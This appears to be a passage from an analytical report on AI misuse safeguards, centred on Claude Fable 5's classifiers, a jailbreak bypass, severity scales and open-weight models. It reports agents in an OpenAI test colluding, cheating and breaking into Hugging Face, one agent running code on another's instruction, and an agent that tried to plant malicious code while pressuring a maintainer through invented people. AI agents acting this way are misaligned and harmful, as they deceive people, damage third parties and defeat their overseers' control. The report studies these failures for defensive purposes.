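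The paper also does not provide a finished system, because it only lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts in the training data. Tests of other guardrails that predict the results of an agent's actions have had mixed results. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that they could give useful protection, but the benefit varied between models and settings. The guardrails also needed much more compute and sometimes kept agents from finishing their tasks. Relying more heavily on the predictions did not steadily improve safety.

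*AI Safety* (2026) gives Scientist AI a more modest role, as one of several partly independent controls. If an agent proposed installing a software update, the predictor would estimate the likely benefits and harms, and other checks would supplement its assessment. The predictor could then make some mistakes and still be useful, provided the other checks didn't make the same ones.

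## What happened when the release of Claude Fable 5 depended on its classifiers?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, relying on classifiers to keep users away from its most dangerous abilities. In April, it had judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a model of this kind, and had given the first such model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the move from limited to public release took less than three months. Three days after the launch, the US government restricted Fable 5 because of a reported bypass, and Anthropic took it offline for everyone. It came back on 1 July with one more classifier.

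### The launch

Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on the same day to vetted defenders with fewer safeguards. The classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to collect answers to train a rival model. When they flagged a request, the system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and told the user. Redwood Research had proposed this kind of rerouting years earlier. Because an honest user whose request is wrongly flagged still gets an answer, a developer can set a lower threshold for flagging than it could if every flag meant a refusal.

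Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, because it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough.

Before launch, bounty hunters spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. An outside partner sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. However, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short period of testing. Anthropic wrote in the launch announcement that it probably couldn't prevent such jailbreaks completely, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

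Anthropic's system card describes a restriction hidden from users, under which the model would give less effective help with developing frontier language models. AI researchers objected loudly, and a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress. Anthropic apologized in a statement to WIRED, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, and admitted making "the wrong tradeoff". It then replaced the hidden restriction with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. This was an improvement, because a researcher who gets a quietly weakened answer can't tell a safeguard from an ordinary mistake.

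### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

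The administration and Anthropic describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames the company's dismissive response, while a source close to Anthropic says it never refused to fix anything. A source close to the company also told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the release several times beforehand and met no objection.

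The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

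The more important disagreement is about what the bypass exposed. Administration officials told Fox Business that it gave access to the restricted model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's statement that Friday described a small number of minor software flaws, all previously known. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added a detail missing from that statement: in one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

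Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Anthropic tried eight models on the exploit code, and all of them could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Kimi is open-source, as Techzine notes, so an attacker could have done this work without an account at any American company.

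These comparisons are Anthropic's own, and it had an incentive to play down the problem, but they have some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report, which Anthropic had given her, and told Axios that the model had done ordinary defensive work, exactly as intended. Techzine, which is suspicious of Anthropic's motives, also considers the bypass minor, though it says it knows little about the details. Fox Business gives no example of anything the bypass produced that weaker models could not.

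### The return

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also gives the last two dates.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and that whatever gets through is too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tried the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the repair as a single filter aimed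 at one technique.

The repair probably removed very little risk. The system sends a blocked request to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same flaws and write the same exploit code. Unless Opus 4.8's safeguards stop the request, the user still gets much the same help. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during everyday coding and debugging.

### What the classifiers were meant to block

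After the return, Anthropic published a detailed list of what it wanted the cyber classifiers to stop. Much of the list concerns dual-use work, which helps both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known legitimate users |
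| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but still block a large share |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from some false positives |

Anthropic wanted the classifiers to block only the discovery of software flaws that Fable 5 could find and other models couldn't. It didn't want to stop all searches for flaws because, it argues, defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds a flaw and reports it responsibly.

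This rule is hard for a classifier to apply. When someone asks a model to check a program, nobody knows yet what it will find, let alone whether GPT-5.5 would have found it too. Whether a competing model would find the same thing also changes whenever another company releases a better one.

Anthropic dealt with such uncertainty through what it calls a safety margin. The classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so a harmful request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the damage from weak jailbreaks, because an attacker who shifts the classifier's judgement slightly gets through only requests within the margin, which are probably harmless. Anthropic considers Amazon's bypass one of these weak jailbreaks.

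But a larger margin blocks more harmless work, which creates more ways to get past the block without gaining anything dangerous. Each of these counts as a jailbreak, and an official who hears only that the safeguards failed may reasonably fear that someone gained access to something dangerous.

### Security work that the classifiers refuse

At launch, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would probably block some benign requests at first. Three days later, it acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad. The safeguards affected under 5% of sessions on average, but that low average doesn't help people who work in security, because their ordinary requests fall into the blocked categories. Anthropic describes high-risk dual-use work as part of their daily routine.

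Moussouris made the complaint most strongly, telling Axios that every AI model has to be able to help defenders with the kind of work in Amazon's report, or they won't keep up with attackers. On this view, the new classifier made things worse by blocking work the model should have done.

Anthropic's main remedy has been to loosen the classifiers for people it has verified. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the company divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers in October. Defense Access covers work such as investigating incidents and analysing malware. Red Team Access adds attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Specialized Access is for the few organisations that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic and the US government review those applicants together.

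Anthropic measured the effect on a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, by giving it ten simulated multistage attacks and five attempts at each. With the safeguards used for the public, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

The 46 blocks under Defense Access were not necessarily mistakes, since these were attack exercises, but they show how much a user's tier matters. A team with Red Team Access can get a model to complete two-thirds of the exercises, while an independent researcher with the same skills can't apply for that tier.

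### The demand for an unbreakable guardrail

In *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treated the shutdown as a demand for guardrails that nobody could get around, and agreed with the security experts who say no such guardrails exist. Anthropic took a similar position in its statement of 12 June, saying that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably not possible for any developer. It argued that if one narrow bypass were enough reason to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything new.

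It isn't clear that the government ever held to such a standard. According to Anthropic, the order gave no specific details of its security concern. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The source was objecting to the company's response, not demanding perfection. The government also lifted the controls in return for a classifier that stops one known technique slightly less than 100% of the time. Officials accepted a prompt repair and closer cooperation, whatever they had said they wanted in June.

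In January 2024, Marcus and Katie Conrad warned that guardrails must be neither too restrictive nor too permissive, and that none had managed this. Fable 5 fits the warning well, since users were complaining about needless blocks in the same week that Amazon got past the classifiers. Marcus also insists that this is a problem with all generative AI, not just Anthropic's. Adding a classifier doesn't answer his objection if the classifier is also a language model with similar weaknesses.

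Marcus and Anthropic largely agree on the facts but disagree about what follows. He thinks society must either curtail language models until there is a better technology or live with the consequences. But those consequences depend heavily on how good the safeguards are. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that any universal jailbreak for Fable 5 would probably cost more than $14,000 to find, while an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked across the cyber domain cost $24. The higher cost could deter a bored teenager, but it would not stop a criminal group that expects a ransom of $75,000, and Marcus's pessimism about such groups seems justified.

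### Grading jailbreaks

In June, the two sides had no agreed way to rate the severity of the bypass. Software engineers use a scale called CVSS to rate the severity of ordinary security flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a problem nobody can fully solve needs a similar scale, so that organisations know which cases to deal with first.

Anthropic published a draft in July, after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the results:

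- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero.

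A jailbreak that provides no capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, however easy it is to use. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which an assessor can raise but not lower. An assessor might raise it, for instance, when the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives the example of a publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack, which is CJS-4. Getting the model to reproduce a harmless example from common tutorials is CJS-0.

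Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have scored highly, but the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

The Amazon bypass would presumably also be rated CJS-0, since by Anthropic's account weaker models could do everything it exposed. Anthropic had just lost its best model over a bypass, so it has an obvious interest in a scale that rates such bypasses at zero. The reasoning is still sound, because an attacker gains nothing from a jailbreak that produces what they could get elsewhere, but someone other than the developer should compare what a jailbreak produces with what is available elsewhere.

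The scale measures how much harm a jailbreak adds beyond what attackers can already do, so every poorly protected model lowers the score of a jailbreak on a well-protected one. If several developers release capable models with weak safeguards, each can truthfully say that a failure of its own safeguards adds little harm, but the scale can't measure the harm from all of these models together.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has since released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework for comment until 21 December 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it as strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though Tom's Hardware, which published the article, could not confirm a connection. The framework has four criteria nearly identical to the draft's, each scored from zero to three, and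 capability gain sets an upper as well as a lower limit on the rating. The forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of zero may still need fixing through ordinary security practice.

Techzine noted in July that OpenAI was missing from Anthropic's list of partners, and predicted that few companies would adopt the scale. OpenAI's membership in the forum makes wider adoption more likely, at least among American developers. For now, the forum advises against relying on its framework.

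### A small breach and its price

If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing, but it led Anthropic to withdraw a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The defenders who had just received Mythos 5 lost it for at least two weeks, although they could still use older models. In response, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, advance copies of its threat reports, and computing power for government research.

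The episode also affected other developers. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would now have to go through the administration, and another person called this "a de-facto licensing regime". According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Techzine reports that OpenAI held back the public release of GPT-5.6 and chose a staggered one, apparently because of what had happened to Fable.

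The government had some reason for alarm on the first day. Anthropic had spent months describing models of this class as exceptionally dangerous, and an official who learns of a bypass can't tell immediately whether it works only for harmless tasks. AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak made a wider failure plausible. A short pause while CAISI checked would have been easy to defend, but a ban based on nationality is harder to justify because it does nothing to close a bypass. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants them to do it through a transparent process set out in law.

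Political pressure can also change which weaknesses a developer works on. Since the shutdown, Anthropic has opened a public programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks and set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, but its programme for jailbreaks involving biological and other weapons of mass destruction remains closed to most researchers. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* attributes the difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk.

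## Which dangers do these safeguards not reach?

A classifier can stop a harmful answer only if the request passes through a system that runs it and something in the text looks harmful. An attacker who has their own copy of a model avoids the classifier altogether. Other harms get past it because they look like ordinary work, and in 2026 some began with the models themselves during testing. Better external safeguards could close several of these gaps, but the rest need other kinds of protection.

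### Models that anyone can copy

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't ban anyone who runs a copy or withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Safety training stays in the weights, but people who have them can often reverse it easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In AISI's July 2026 tests of two leading open-weight models, one of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task, but its refusals barely slowed the testers. Davies has also seen much less progress in protecting models whose weights the attacker holds than in protecting closed ones.

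For now, the main protection is that open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Researchers measure the lag as the time between a closed model first reaching a given level on a set of tests and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses an index that combines many benchmarks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of that index for cyber skills, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate.

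| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

These figures come from different tests, so they don't form a trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking skills, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, had since narrowed. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate of about three months for general ability in October 2025, so by that measure the gap had grown slightly by May 2026.

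The real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host open-weight models for these tests may run them badly.

### Why the protection expires

The lag limits what even excellent safeguards on a closed model can achieve. Suppose a new closed model is the first that could help a novice make a weapon. Getting past its safeguards takes E days, and an equally capable open-weight model comes out L days after it. Someone who starts t days after the closed model's release can either work on getting past the safeguards or wait for the open model. The safeguards therefore delay them by at most

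min(E, L − t)

and by nothing once t is greater than L. With the 90-day evasion cost from the earlier invented case and a lag of 120 days, the delay is 90 days for someone who starts immediately, 60 days for someone who starts after two months, and zero after four. If people start at a steady rate, the average delay over the model's first year is about 18 days. Making the safeguards four times as hard to get past would raise that average only to about 20 days.

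This calculation assumes that attackers can run the open model and that its developer hasn't removed the dangerous knowledge. It also assumes that the lag is the same for every skill. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from its cyber results, so the lag for biological weapons could be quite different.

Even when open models trail closed ones by only a short time on average, the best closed models can also be much more capable. The open models in AISI's July tests matched closed ones from November 2025 and February 2026, before the jump in hacking skill that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. AISI doesn't claim to know how soon open models will make the same jump. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, to be significantly less capable than the strongest American models. Kimi K3, which replaced it as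 the best open-weight model, still trailed those models by a wide margin in a joint test by AISI and CAISI, though its safeguards didn't block offensive work at all (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

It seems premature to call restrictions on the best closed models pointless, as *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) did in June, but a later test by the evaluation company Vals gives that view more support. An open-weight DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives in simulated break-ins, compared with 81% for a restricted OpenAI model, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a WIRED report. The gap was larger in the harder of two scenarios, where DeepSeek met 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model met 27. But an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek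 and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model, so an attacker on a fixed budget could try several times as often with DeepSeek.

No external layer run by the original developer can close this gap. Companies that rent out computers running open-weight models could add their own classifiers, and *AI safety is not a model property* suggests requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. That would catch attackers who rent but not those who use their own hardware, and Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Developers can do the most before release, when they can still test the model, remove some of its knowledge or keep the weights private. American policy puts little pressure on them to do so. The White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models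 but leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

A thief who copied the weights shared by Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would immediately get all the abilities of the restricted version without the classifiers around the public one. Classifiers can't help after that, but ordinary security can make the theft harder by limiting who can reach the weights and how much data can leave the machines that hold them. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised tighter control over access to weights, shortly after discovering that its own agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

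### Customers who retrain the model

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training a private copy further on the customer's own examples. A law firm might do this to get contracts in its house style. Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training, sometimes in ways the examples don't suggest. In one case, training on insecure code made a model express a wish to harm people.

External safeguards can close most of this gap, because the developer still runs the tuned copy. The input and output classifiers are separate programs, so they keep working even if the copy no longer refuses anything. The developer can also screen the customer's examples and test the copy before the customer can use it. If that isn't enough, it can limit fine-tuning of its strongest models to customers it has vetted.

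A linear probe is less dependable here, since fine-tuning changes the activations it reads. In theory, a customer who chooses the training examples may also be able to teach the model a secret key, which could get their messages past any efficient prompt filter, as Ball and colleagues proved. This is a good reason to screen those examples and not rely on text filters alone.

### Harm assembled from harmless answers

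Usage monitoring can link the innocent-looking parts of a harmful project if they all come from one account, but it works much less well if the attacker spreads them over several companies.

In the earlier example, an attacker who sent 200 disguised requests from one account had about a 97% chance of setting off at least five flags. If the attacker divides the requests equally among five companies, the chance that at least one company records five or more flags falls to about 22%. With ten companies, it is under 3%. The classifiers are just as accurate, but each company receives only a fraction of the requests and is less likely to see enough of them to notice a pattern.

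The operator of the chikungunya platform moved work between companies in this way after Anthropic's ban. An attacker can also give the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to a strong, guarded model and the openly harmful parts to a weaker one that doesn't refuse, so the filters around the strong model have nothing harmful to detect.

The same problem exists outside language models. OpenAI (2026) reported that when its agents attacked another company in July 2026, they used several public web services that they didn't need to break into. Each service handled what looked like normal traffic.

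Developers could close part of this gap by sharing what their external safeguards flag, and Anthropic already passes some of its findings to competitors. But to connect one person's requests, they would need to recognise that person across services, and a shared record of everyone's suspicious questions would seriously intrude on privacy. The record would also miss anything an attacker asks a model running on their own computer.

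### When nobody asks for the harm

Misuse safeguards are designed to detect users with a harmful purpose. An AI agent can do damage even when its user means no harm, as happened in two incidents in July 2026.

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Of these, 198 had never been solved by any of its models. The agents attempting the tasks were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but some that were stuck began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal system. About 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones. They then found a way onto the internet and looked for answers. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran their own code on 41 of the programs that process its datasets.

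The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they kept going because they had read online that the test also checked how an agent reached its answer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a smaller case from the end of the same month. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took the 19 unauthorised actions mentioned earlier. AISI had given them a hacking challenge on a simulated network, but they targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious instance, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

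Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they shouldn't be read as 19 separate incidents. Some of the tasks were faulty and led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going outside the exercise. But agents also went outside the exercise in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't say for certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

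Both incidents show that safeguards built for customers may be missing where developers and testers use the same models. OpenAI acknowledges that its research work often runs without these safeguards. Neither incident is evidence that misuse filters fail, because OpenAI and AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers on purpose to test the model alone. AISI had also deliberately given its agents internet access, so they didn't escape from anything. The contractor traffic that bypassed Anthropic's biology classifiers for almost a year was another case of missing safeguards, though Anthropic had not intended it.

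OpenAI says the filters it uses for customers would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. That is probably true but doesn't help much, because they would have flagged the authorised part of the test too. A filter that looks for hacking can't distinguish an attack on a practice target from an attack on Hugging Face, because the difference is in what the agent had permission to do.

The instructions that surround OpenAI's products may have been more useful. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the company's standard software and instructions for customers cut attacks on systems outside the test to less than 1% of the previous rate. Developers can therefore steer a model to stay within bounds, just as attackers can steer it astray, but other text can still push it the other way. In July, that text came from other agents. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's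 system, then ran it when another agent told it to.

### What monitoring an agent adds

Monitoring an agent means checking its actions against its assigned task, whoever assigned it. A monitor can examine the commands the agent runs and the reasoning it writes down, and can alert a person or stop the work when the agent exceeds its permissions. The monitor could run during a hacking test without blocking the test.

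OpenAI already monitored much of its internal coding work this way, but not these evaluations. It says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring for the kinds of behaviour it found in that incident, so this is weaker evidence about the next one, which may look different. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning also depends on the agent writing down what it is doing.

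An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. A security tool warned OpenAI of suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, and responders traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. The company learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

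AISI stopped every run within an hour of its first alert on 28 July, but by then the behaviour had been going on for three days. The alert came from general network security, and nothing was monitoring the agents as they worked. AISI is now adding real-time monitoring and stricter limits on internet access.

Better external safeguards could therefore largely close this gap, mostly by extending to research the protection that customers' traffic already has. But in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Training still had some effect in July, since a number of OpenAI's agents found the message board and declined to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But enough others carried on for the attack to succeed.

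### Persuasion and other lawful harms

Some harms build up from text that is legal and often welcome. A good campaign speech and good propaganda may contain the same sentences, so a classifier may be unable to tell them apart. Even a filter that blocked every false statement could leave nearly all of the harm in place. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading content on social media had about 50 times the effect of false content.

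Slow influence on a single person is harder still to detect. Someone could come to rely on an assistant's political opinions over a year without sending or receiving a single message that anyone would want to block. Experiments like AISI's large studies of how conversational models persuade people, published in *Science*, could help a developer measure the influence of its own models. The developer would still have to decide how much influence is too much, and if it blocked answers for being too persuasive, it would exert considerable political influence itself.

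External safeguards can close only part of this gap. Usage monitoring can find an organised campaign, such as one account running dozens of fake news sites. For the rest, Narayanan and Kapoor favour defences on the platforms where people meet the content, for example software that detects and labels automated accounts.

### Whoever controls the filters

External safeguards restrain the customers of the company that runs them, but not the company itself. Its managers choose what the classifiers block and which accounts are exempt, and its researchers may use versions of the model without classifiers. Outside testers such as AISI can also have the filters switched off. If the company doesn't monitor its own traffic, an employee could use the strongest model available to spy on a critic or attack a competitor without setting off any alarm.

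A company can better protect against a rogue employee by requiring two people to approve unfiltered access and keeping logs that the person with that access can't change. These measures are much weaker if the people in charge are misusing the model, because they can change the rules. Someone outside the company then has to be able to check for misuse.

The Hugging Face investigation was a real outside check, and the public knows more because of it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days to form their own view of what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. But OpenAI invited them after an incident it had already disclosed. A company that was hiding deliberate misuse would have no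 reason to invite investigators.

Even an honest developer has little incentive to look hard for some dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if a company builds the best possible test of whether its model can help hackers, it may discover a form of misuse it can't prevent, and then have to admit it is releasing the model anyway. They argue that independent groups should lead this testing. Independent testers could also examine unfiltered internal use, provided they have a right of access that the company can't withdraw.

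### Defences where attacks arrive

Defences at the point of attack work whether the attacker used a guarded model, an open one or no model. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code in AISI's incident didn't need anyone's account records. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI notes that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance, which is a weak defence against more capable agents.

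Hugging Face also discovered the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack with its agents, and credits Hugging Face's own AI tools with much of the detection and analysis. When Hugging Face first asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, their filters blocked the requests, so it ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead (Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026)). The attacker had operated with such filters turned off. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access through its programme for trusted defenders, which would have been more useful before the attack.

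For biological weapons, the equivalent defences are in the physical world. A would-be attacker needs a laboratory, equipment and materials, so suppliers can check who is buying. Better ventilation and faster vaccine production would limit the damage from a natural outbreak as well as a deliberate one.

Safeguards on closed models can give defenders time to build these defences. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as a preparation period, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers get something similar without filters. Some evidence suggests that defenders use this period. A post reproduced by Mediafax summarises a study of 13 large American companies that got early access to Claude Mythos Preview. They disclosed about 120% more software flaws, measured against 267 Chinese technology companies that couldn't use the model. The gain was about 40% when measured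 against 26 large companies from outside China, and Anthropic had chosen the participants, so the true effect is uncertain.

Finding a security flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix, and publishing the fix can help attackers. Browser developers often publish the code for a fix before the update reaches users. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Classifiers on closed models don't stop attacks built with open-weight models. Browser makers can reduce the danger by shipping updates sooner after they publish the code.

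Many defenders can't move that quickly. In October 2026, so many critical flaws became public that people in the industry called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mentions reports that emergency response teams were strained, but sees the extra people and money going into repairs as a sign that the system was working. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article replies that hospitals can't change their tactics within a week as ransomware gangs can.
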